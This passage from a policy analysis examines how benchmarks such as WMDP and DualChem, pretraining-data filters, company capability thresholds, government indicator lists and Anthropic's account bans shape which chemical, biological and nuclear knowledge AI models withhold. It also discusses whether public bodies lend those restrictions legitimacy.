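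The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard, alongside removing information from models and limiting what nuclear operators publish. It does not report that any member has adopted the method. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that the group releases material on this subject only after experts have reviewed it, so some members could have adopted the method without announcing it.

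OpenAI works closely with the same nuclear laboratories. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, from the Department of Energy, describes a partnership in which Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia use OpenAI's models on national security problems. OpenAI also has a memorandum with the department on scientific research. These agreements are meant to give government scientists access to OpenAI's models, not to give OpenAI the government's indicators.

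Wider adoption would also leave out open-weight models, because anyone who runs one privately can simply leave the classifier off.

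## Test questions as working definitions, and who writes them

Even with the NNSA's indicators, Anthropic needed hundreds of labelled prompts to check whether its classifier applied them as the agency intended. A broad category such as "chemical weapons risk" needs labelled cases even more, because it could cover most of a chemistry degree until somebody writes down particular cases and marks which ones count. Test questions are a common way to do this. A few organisations write many of the questions that governments and AI companies use, and engineers have turned one set into a filter that controls what a model learns.

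Developers also need scores on such questions to judge whether a model may have reached a capability threshold, because they can't determine this from the threshold's wording alone. In 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger CBRN safeguards as a precaution because its models' rising scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

### DualChem

The chemistry benchmark DualChem is a good case for judging how far test questions can define hazardous knowledge, because the US government helped plan it. Scale AI built it under a research agreement signed with CAISSI in February 2025, and published the results in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Government specialists then advised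 on the scope and the question taxonomy. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, developed the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed them.

DualChem's 600 questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. They are realistic questions that either a graduate student or someone planning harm might ask, whereas many older safety tests rely on openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave FedScoop the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, because the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

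Scale tested more than 30 models. Sehwag reports that they answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32 percent without a language model and about 48 percent with one. The models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but usually answered it anyway. Their ratings of how serious a scenario was matched the experts' only weakly.

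The improvement from 32 to 48 percent is large, but it mainly shows that a language model helps people with chemistry, including legitimate work such as drug development. It is evidence of uplift towards harm only if the questions resemble the problems that a would-be attacker would struggle with. The government specialists' advice on the taxonomy matters because they are better placed than most chemists to know what those problems are.

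DualChem makes "chemical risk" more definite by showing which parts of chemistry the government's advisers thought worth measuring, but it does not settle which questions a model should refuse. Unlike BioTIER's prompts, which each come with a recommended response to the general public, DualChem's are ambiguous by design, and a refusal could easily be a mistake. Sehwag's team expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Even if they had, someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies a refusal. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that policy decisions belong to the government. But CAISSI's remit is measurement, so in practice the companies still decide.

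Scale also keeps the questions private, because models can learn the answers to a widely distributed test. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but outside scientists cannot judge the choice of questions, just as they cannot judge UK AISI's unpublished tasks.

### Contractors for governments and companies

CAISSI also buys expertise from smaller specialists. In August 2025 NIST signed a basic ordering agreement with SecureBio, which sets the terms for future purchases without committing the government to make any. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* gives a ceiling of $3 million but lists only one order, worth about $332,000, or roughly 3 percent of CAISSI's annual budget. In October 2025 Signature Science (2025), a Texas scientific consultancy, announced a basic ordering agreement to develop chemical and biological benchmarks. The announcement also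 gives a $3 million ceiling but does not make clear whether several contractors share it.

Signature Science has sold AI safety consulting since 2023, including work with developers to look for ways a model could help someone cause harm. It and SecureBio both contributed to Anthropic's biological tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic and the American government have used the same two suppliers.

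The European Commission's AI Office has hired from the same small field. Its three-year contract on CBRN risks went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, with SecureBio, GovAI, SaferAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as the other members. SecureBio says it will adapt existing biological tests for the Commission, write new ones where coverage is poor, compare models with human experts and build the systems that run the tests.

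The existing tests include SecureBio's best-known product, the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical virology that combine text and images. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that speakers referred to it throughout a congressional hearing on AI and biology, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model documentation or risk frameworks. SecureBio also has unpublished tests, including one on human pathogens.

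SecureBio works for these companies as well as for their regulators. It licenses its tests to several leading developers and assesses their models before release. It has also received grants from what Mueller and Donoughe call the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the industry's Frontier Model Forum, and receives longer-term support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. In 2025 it briefed both CAISI staff who work on biology standards and a committee that advises the US government on export controls.

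Mueller and Donoughe say that SecureBio gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering, and that these fed directly into the design of several frontier models, which they do not name. This less visible service may be SecureBio's most direct influence on models' knowledge. A topic list can determine which documents are left out of a model's training data, and no public body needs to approve it.

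Scale is also tied to a developer, since Meta bought about 49 percent of the company in June 2025. Scale has worked with SecureBio on research as well. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, co-written by SecureBio's Seth Donoughe, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

None of these ties shows that a client has influenced a question, but they are relevant to the risk of regulatory capture. A simpler explanation for the overlap is that few people understand both virology and language models well enough to write such tests, and governments and companies both need those people.

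### WMDP and what its authors left out

Scale and SecureBio staff also helped write the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the question set that AI researchers have used most widely for this purpose. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The project had more than 50 authors, including researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

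The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* announced a first version of the test with 4,157 questions and cited a warning in a White House executive order that models could help people develop weapons. Academics and technical consultants, rather than the government, wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, according to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*.

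The test's developers removed sensitive and export-controlled information so that they could publish it safely. The remaining questions cover knowledge close to the hazard, on the assumption that a model that knows this material probably knows more dangerous things too, which is why the test's name includes "proxy". The assumption is reasonable for a quick measurement, but it matters more when somebody uses the test to decide what knowledge to delete from a model, because the examples leave out the most dangerous material.

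Along with the biology questions, Li, Pan and colleagues assembled two collections of scientific papers. The "forget" set contains 24,453 papers, including those from which they drew questions, and the "retain" set contains 66,360 papers on general biology. Thousands of papers already sorted into hazardous and acceptable are close to ideal for training a filter, which is hard to do with multiple-choice questions alone.

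### How *Deep Ignorance* built its filter

*Deep Ignorance*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, took its definition of hazardous biology from WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract scientific terms that rarely appear in general text from 15,231 of the "forget" papers. A second check tested each term for relevance to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in the hazardous set, so it could still appear more often in ordinary biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including common ones such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

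The strong filter removed every document with two or more of these terms. A weaker version did the same for the main part of training, but in a shorter final stage, which used more scientific text, it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that could restore them. The researchers had trained that classifier partly on the WMDP papers.

The main training set contained about 410 million documents, so removing 8.4 percent of them meant discarding about 35 million. The team then compared the resulting models:

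| | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main training | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, final stage | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| WMDP biology, choosing from four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU test) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score 25 percent on either version of the WMDP test. On the first version, the weaker filter cut the model's advantage over guessing from 18 points to 9. On the second, which makes it harder to eliminate implausible answers, both filtered models scored close to 25 percent. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge and added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

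The first row of WMDP scores excludes 405 of the 1,273 biology questions because three language models could answer them from the options alone. On the full set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. A WMDP score therefore partly measures skill at multiple-choice tests, as well as hazardous knowledge.

The filter removed a lot of harmless text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the documents labelled hazardous, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged had that label. Even after the classifier rechecked flagged documents, the weaker filter discarded a news report about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false-positive rates are probably high and say they preferred to remove too much.

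How many documents a filter removes depends heavily on its cut-off. The classifier estimated the probability that a document was hazardous, and the weaker filter discarded any flagged document above about 1 percent. This removed 5.0 percent of the documents in the final stage. An "extra weak" version used the same WMDP papers as its definition but had a cut-off of 50 percent, and it removed only 2.0 percent of the documents in that stage.

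The results may also understate how much filtering harms legitimate users. The team separately tested harmless biology knowledge with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with WMDP. If filtering made the model less useful to a vaccine researcher, that loss would hardly count against the filter and might even look like a success.

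In the same experiment, WMDP's papers defined what the filter should remove, and its questions measured whether the filter had worked. The team also used the "forget" papers when it tried to restore the missing knowledge. Using WMDP throughout was convenient, but it could not show whether WMDP's boundary was right. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real use requires a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and write that they "do not confront this challenge here".

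The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and did not perform as well as other open models of their size. The results may therefore not fully apply to the largest systems.

### Anthropic's experiment with filtering

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, started from the company's written rules on CBRN content rather than the WMDP papers. They trained a small model on examples labelled harmful or harmless and had it score every document in the training data. They removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold but do not say what share of the data these made up.

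This is a partial exception to the idea that only test questions make a category definite, since written rules and labelled examples also defined the hazard. But the team still needed questions to check their filters. They had no labelled documents for this, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. A version of the model without the usual refusals wrote the "harmful" documents by answering WMDP questions, and the ordinary version wrote the "harmless" ones by answering general science questions.

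Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from the written rules, was the most accurate filter in this check. It scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but was too expensive to run on all the training data. The smaller model scored 0.94. But when the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recheck documents that the smaller model had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data ended up with slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

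With the small model alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which cut the margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing by a third. The team saw no significant loss in general knowledge, science, writing or code, and results in mathematics were noisy. The effect was real but modest, and the unfiltered model's score was low to begin with. Always picking the longest answer would probably have scored higher than the unfiltered model, at least on the biology questions.

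WMDP also has no radiological or nuclear section, so the experiment could not show whether the filter removed material from those two of the four CBRN categories.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the two teams' similar results. The agreement is good evidence that filtering works as a technique, but weaker evidence that either team removed the right things, because both measured success with WMDP. Anjali Gopal was also an author of both WMDP and Anthropic's paper.

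### From experiments to products

It is hard to tell how closely the filters in commercial models resemble these. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies could certainly filter their data but were "incredibly secretive" about it. OpenAI disclosed that it had reused earlier CBRN filters to filter hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues note that no developer had described its method, how much it removed and what difference that made.

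*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of papers from January 2026, highlights later work that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, with better results. Such a method could remove a dangerous passage from a virology paper and leave the rest, but someone would still have to define what counts as dangerous.

WMDP often still provides that definition. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a November paper on unlearning, uses WMDP's papers as the material to forget and Wikipedia text as the material to keep. In the same month, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used WMDP's chemistry questions to assess a new model's hazardous knowledge. The report calls the questions a standardised and public proxy, but notes that they cannot show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation. WMDP's developers chose these questions more than two years earlier, when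 models were far weaker, and deliberately left out the most sensitive chemistry.

### Comparability and shared blind spots

Using the same tests widely helps both regulators and small developers. If every company writes its own, a regulator cannot tell whether a lower score means a safer model or a harder test, a problem GovAI found in Europe. Writing good questions is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for WMDP's datasets and tests. A small developer without biologists on its staff could hardly repeat that work, but shared tests give it a reasonable place to start.

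The main disadvantage of sharing a test is that everyone inherits its omissions. A subject that SecureBio overlooked could go untested by a company, CAISI and the AI Office. The plan to include the Virology Capabilities Test in the Commission's assessments carries this risk, because companies already use the test. If the AI Office repeats it and gets the same score, it will have checked the company's result, but not whether the test covers the right dangers. Developers might also have tuned their models to a test they know well.

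SecureBio's record is one reason to rely on specialists, though. Its BioTIER prompts exposed a blind spot that the companies shared, even though they had made their judgments separately.

The tests may miss some benefits as well as some dangers. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article, accepts that testing whether a model can recall hazardous facts catches a real risk, but calls for tests of defensive work too. It suggests giving a model a customs anomaly, an image of a facility or a chain of purchases and checking whether the model notices signs of a chemical threat. Without such tests, a developer could remove chemical knowledge that investigators need and see only better safety scores.

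The AI Office's contract already provides for new tests where existing ones are inadequate. These new tests would be a better check on the shared definitions if specialists outside the present group wrote some of them without first seeing SecureBio's questions. The government could then compare the specialists' questions with SecureBio's and investigate any topic that only one set covered.

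## Whether public categories change company decisions or only rename them

Relabelling, in which a company describes its own judgment using a public body's category, can be hard to spot. For example, a developer that had blocked questions about nerve agents for years could start accurately describing the same blocks as compliance with the EU Code of Practice.

### A counterfactual test

One way to detect relabelling is to ask whether the company would restrict something different if the public body had said nothing, or if it had said something else. The two answers can differ. Suppose a regulator tells a developer to block detailed questions about a dangerous virus, and the developer already does so. The developer would have blocked them even if the regulator had said nothing. But if the developer would have obeyed an instruction to answer hospital researchers, then the regulator had influence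 and happened to agree with the company. The public standard is only a new name if neither silence nor a different instruction would have changed what the company restricts.

The evidence is indirect because no one can observe what companies would have done without the public categories. It helps to know whether a restriction existed before the public text and whether it remained after a government withdrew the text. Companies that a rule doesn't cover also provide a comparison. All of this evidence can mislead, because a company that expects a law may act early and make the law look redundant when it takes effect. Officials also consult companies while drafting, so shared wording could have come from either side.

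### How the wording spread from 2023 to 2025

Five early documents, three public and two from companies, describe the danger in similar terms.

| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments by seven companies at the White House | Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways that systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" |
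| September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | Models that "substantially increase the risk" of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | "High" risk if a model enables "anyone with basic training in a CBRN-related field" to create a CBRN threat |
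| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve |

Later public texts reused the phrase about barriers to entry from earlier ones. The two company policies instead describe how much a model adds to the danger or whom it helps. But the White House negotiated the July 2023 commitments with the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so it did not decide the wording alone.

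With capability thresholds, by contrast, public bodies mostly generalised what a few companies were already doing. Anthropic used thresholds in its 2023 policy, and OpenAI published its own version three months later. Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and the EU Code later required tiers of risk.

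The focus on beginners is harder to trace. Biden's order mentioned "non-experts" seven weeks before OpenAI's framework mentioned people with basic training. OpenAI may have followed the government, or both could have drawn on research. Gupta and colleagues cite a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave dual-use information to non-scientists. Its results came out in June 2023, before all five documents.

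Companies were also examining these risks before any of the five texts existed. OpenAI had outside experts test whether GPT-4 could help with all four kinds of CBRN weapon before releasing it in March 2023. The CBRN grouping is older and came from governments, whose armed forces and emergency services had used it for years.

When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he created something close to a test of whether Anthropic's restrictions depended on it. Four months later, the company introduced stronger CBRN safeguards with Claude Opus 4. Other pressures remained, including the European Code then in preparation, so the episode shows only that the restrictions did not need this particular order.

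### Company thresholds for biology in 2026

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the biological thresholds of three leading companies as of July.

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds" in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Significant help to threat actors such as expert-backed teams, with potential damage far beyond that of Covid-19 |
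| Google DeepMind | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None published |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the whole technical process without human help |

The lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind match fairly well. All three concern people with limited skills or resources, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's both concern known weapons. But Anterola and colleagues consider the agreement "only textual". OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm. Researchers must also define "novice" before they can run an experiment. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts of Amazon's uplift study, Gupta and colleagues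 recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the field. A study of people with no scientific training might give a different result for the same model.

The companies have also reached different conclusions. Anthropic has treated its lower threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI has treated models since GPT-5 as having reached its "High" level, both as a precaution. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The models may have differed in ability, or the companies may have set their thresholds at different levels. Outsiders cannot tell which, partly because companies often rely on private tests.

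The upper thresholds differ, and the EU Code does little to align them. A company could comply with the Code while having only one CBRN tier, until one of its models crossed that tier.

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower threshold. It also acknowledged that, on a literal reading of the upper threshold, "many models already" gave expert teams significant help. The company rejected that reading as a poor guide to the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text. Its judgment of the threshold's purpose therefore matters more than the wording, which leaves an outside auditor with little to check.

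By then, Anthropic's policy had also stopped naming in advance the test results that would show a model had crossed a threshold. It instead requires "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe. This change made the public policy less measurable, even though the EU Code had called for measurable tiers nine months earlier. However, the Commission could not yet enforce anything, and the company may give the AI Office more exact criteria than it publishes.

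Anterola and colleagues want companies to adopt a common minimum threshold that outsiders could measure, but they conclude that nobody can set one for biology yet. Anthropic's trials show why. Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores on written protocols 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just short of the twofold increase that the company had chosen in advance as a signal. The samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so the true figures could easily have been above twofold.

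The proposed minimum is based on a simple model in which an attack has six stages and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If every stage had a 50 percent chance, the whole attack would succeed about 1.6 percent of the time. An AI model that made one stage certain would double that to 3.1 percent. But Anterola and colleagues would count uplift only if it were concentrated in the stages where physical obstacles and hands-on skill matter most, because they fear that the threshold could otherwise be met by gains in information that make little practical difference. This restriction is reasonable when the practical stages are nearly impossible, but it would also exclude some cases in which the risk really doubles. Even a measured threshold would therefore depend on a judgment about which kinds of help count.

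Agreement on thresholds would leave open what must happen once a model crosses one. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed standard for judging the safeguards required at that point or for strengthening them as models improve. It recommends that companies report results on shared tests for each type of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. It also recommends that companies assess each version of a model separately and strengthen its safeguards as uplift grows, even if the model stays in the same tier.

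Until something like this exists, companies with strong safeguards and companies with weak ones can both claim to meet the same public requirement. Google and OpenAI had both signed the same Code, but their models' refusal rates on BioTIER moved in opposite directions between May and July 2026.

### Applying the test at five levels

For broad risk categories in biology and chemistry, the evidence mostly points to relabelling. The leading companies worried about both fields before public bodies asked them to, and they continued after the American order was no longer in force. Public categories more plausibly influenced company decisions on nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI moved both risks out of its main tracked categories in April 2025, and Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover neither. The EU Code still requires both companies to examine these risks, which they would otherwise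 have less reason to do.

No public body has set a capability threshold for biology. Requiring companies to have one made little difference to Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had their own. But if the EU Code had set a specific limit, such as a twofold increase in a beginner's chance of success, a company that preferred a threefold limit would have had to change its policy.

Even a company's own written thresholds do not always determine what it restricts. In April 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-5.5 had reached its "High" level for hacking and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack, completing it in six of ten attempts against two of ten for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that this result triggered no requirement under Anthropic's policy, because the company had dropped its hacking category. Anthropic still limited the model to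 selected organisations.

Among lists of topics and indicators, the NNSA's nuclear list is the clearest example of a public category doing more than renaming a company's decisions, because Anthropic could not have drawn on classified knowledge by itself. In biology, the company's rules changed while the public ones stayed the same. When Anthropic explained why it had blocked almost all biology in Fable 5, it cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which warns that biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". That warning supports caution but is too general to determine which questions to block. The company announced its much narrower rules on 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Both the original rules and the new ones fit within the EU's broad CBRN category.

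Public bodies may not be ready to define hazardous knowledge more specifically. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that policymakers could be caught off guard both by when dangerous capabilities appear and by "what should count as dangerous in the first place".

The US government changed what Scale measured by choosing chemistry as the subject of the DualChem benchmark. But no developer appears to have announced a change to what its models refuse because of the scores.

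Public bodies seldom judge individual conversations, but the US government has some say over who is exempt from the usual restrictions. Anthropic worked with the government to set up the access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants by late August. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only some American organisations could use the model, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on extending access at home and abroad. After the export controls of June, the company would probably hesitate to admit a foreign laboratory over official objections. If so, the government's decision would affect who gets the knowledge, even though the company wrote the rules on which knowledge is sensitive.

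### The scientists Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's decisions about real users show how much a company can do without a public body. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

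Anthropic assessed the work using its own software and staff. In May, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Its investigators looked further, partly because the application named a military research institute as the site. They found the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The company banned the accounts, then shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

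In Anthropic's account, the authorities receive findings but do not take part in the decision. According to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, two former US officials saw the report before publication: Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, and Susan Monarez, who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But neither was speaking for a government, and they reviewed the report, not the bans it describes.

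The definition behind the classifier did not decide every case. In about an hour, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. It also allowed most of the work in two cases involving toxins. Anthropic says this was deliberate, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts designing new compounds. The company banned the accounts in the toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, so it did not have to decide whether the biology was hazardous.

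Anthropic drew on official texts in its assessment. It noted that some of the toxins one researcher's designs were based on were on the Australia Group's control list, and that another project involved a virus on a World Health Organization priority list. Neither list required a ban. Under the American research policy that followed in July, the project on the mosquito-borne virus would probably count as high-risk, but the policy does not bind AI companies or their foreign customers.

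Experts disagree about what Anthropic found. Weber told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious in an interview with Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). He noted that the pathogens already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz would want to examine the researchers' publications, their funding and any evidence that the country had a weapons programme before judging whether the work belonged to one.

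Koblentz has the better case on the published evidence, which does not establish a weapons programme. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research. An intelligence agency could probably find out more about a foreign institute than an AI company can. But the company saw conversations that no agency would normally see, and a ban is easier to reverse than the harm it might prevent.

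The counterfactual test has an unusually clear answer here because Anthropic acted without public bodies telling it which research to block. Gounder notes that no US law required the company to build the classifier or publish the report. Anthropic also presented the decisions as its own, so this was not relabelling. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls to replace voluntary consultations between companies and officials with government reviews of new models.

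### What a public text can change

A public text may matter even if it adds nothing at first, because it can preserve a commitment that a company would later drop. Anthropic has removed hacking and nuclear weapons from the thresholds in its voluntary policy. But when it released Mythos 5.1, it still placed the model's hacking abilities in a risk category under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic had published that framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, and the original version covered hacking and all four CBRN fields. The law therefore seems to have kept some categories in place after the voluntary policy dropped them.

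SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Having to explain a change in public makes it harder to make, but does not prevent it. A company can also keep a category while loosening what it means in practice, as the vaguer thresholds in Anthropic's policy suggest.

Keeping all four fields can be valuable because a danger may turn up in one that companies have stopped emphasising. In Amazon's study of a model before its release, Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field. A study limited to biology and chemistry would have missed this finding, which influenced Amazon's safeguards and deployment decisions. The EU Code may not have prompted the study, since Amazon's own framework already covered CBRN weapons, but the Code requires other signatories to examine all four fields.

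Public commitments can also lead companies without a policy to publish one. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks of this kind in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in the Seoul commitments. Given the timing, the commitments probably led them to publish, or at least to publish then. A review by the evaluator METR, which Anterola and colleagues cite, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it covered. A framework gives outsiders a promise against which to judge the company, though it does not guarantee strict safeguards.

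A common minimum could also affect companies that do not already restrict the knowledge. The platform in Anthropic's first case responded to the ban by routing biology prompts to more permissive models. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not disclose which model received the refused requests or whether it answered them. A rule that bound the other developers might have affected what the virologists could obtain, even if it changed nothing about Claude.

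## Whether public involvement makes the restrictions legitimate

The counterfactual test can show that a public body changed what a company restricts, but not that the body had any right to do so. The NNSA's list clearly influenced how Anthropic monitors Claude, but a nuclear engineer in Brazil could ask why she should accept this monitoring.

Her question is about legitimacy, which has two meanings. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Ruling includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. A government institute's name on a safety report might lead the public to trust a chatbot company without giving the company any right to decide what virologists may learn.

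If an institution has the right to rule, people have reasons to comply even with rules they think are mistaken. Buchanan and Keohane call these reasons content-independent. A chemist who finds a refusal silly may look for a way around it if she regards it as one company's guess, but if a legitimate authority backs it, she has some reason to accept it for now and argue for a change.

### Four sources of legitimacy

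Legal authorisation is the simplest source of legitimacy. Parliaments give unelected regulators their powers through legislation, which, as Scharpf (2003) explains in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, generally sets the purposes a regulator must pursue and the means it may use. A later majority can reverse the regulator's choices or end its independence. Buchanan and Keohane, who write about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, argue that lawful creation is not enough, because many of the states that create such bodies are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. This objection is weaker in a democracy, but a lawfully created agency can still exceed its task or do it badly.

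Expertise can also justify authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of how it does so. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out and criticises that account. Raz's main condition is that people must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by judging for themselves. A graduate student already has good reason not to help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but she probably can't tell which engineering details would help most. The NNSA can, so she does better by deferring to it.

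Raz adds the condition that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. Nuclear weapon design easily meets this condition, but the choice of which disease to study may not, since a scientist could reasonably want to make that choice herself even if a committee would choose slightly better.

Raz argues that an authority's directive replaces the reasons for and against an action, much as a court's verdict settles a dispute. The directive can do this only if the authority has weighed the reasons on both sides. An agency that works to stop the spread of weapons knows a lot about the danger of an AI model's answer, but it may know little about what a hospital or vaccine laboratory loses without it.

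Fair procedure matters most where experts disagree. The experts who rated answers for SciHazard agreed only moderately on which were harmful, so whoever decides what to restrict will sometimes need correcting. Scholars often judge the EU's legitimacy by how well it represents people and how well its policies work. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a third category, "throughput", for the policymaking process in between, which includes accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. For hazardous knowledge, a fair procedure would involve consulting people before deciding what to restrict, publishing the reasons and giving those affected a way to object.

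Democratic accountability answers an objection to relying on expertise. Critics of Raz say that political authority also requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether this bond might come from consent or from membership of a community. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his test fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Scharpf distinguishes "input" legitimacy, which comes from responding to what the governed want, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their common problems effectively. He thinks strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other.

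Scharpf also argues that a policy needs more justification the more it interferes with interests people care about. A mistaken refusal to discuss snake venom does a curious reader very little harm. Keeping a virologist from using the best available research tool is far more serious, even if the same classifier does both.

### The transfer argument

A company that cites a public standard is often implying that its restriction has the standing of the body behind the standard. The argument has four premises:

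1. Restricting knowledge for very many people requires public authority.
2. This public body holds that authority.
3. The body made the decision about what to restrict.
4. The company's restriction follows that decision.

If all four are true, the body's legitimacy extends to the restriction, but only as far as what the body actually decided. A law against selling alcohol to people under 18 gives a shopkeeper the authority to turn away a 17-year-old. If he turns away everyone who looks younger than 30, he is acting on his own judgment, even though he can cite the law. Similarly, a public body that chose only a broad category has authorised some restriction within it, but not any particular refusal.

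The four main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Authority to restrict knowledge | What the public body decided | How far the restriction follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's CBRN category | Substantial: the Commission can order corrections and impose fines | Companies must examine and reduce CBRN risk | The company must act, but it chooses the topics |
| Institute testing | None: both institutes measure and advise | What to test | Companies have improved their security after tests |
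| NNSA indicator list | Strong over Restricted Data, doubtful over public facts | Which signs suggest weapons work | Closely in the classifier's definition, but Anthropic decides how to use it |
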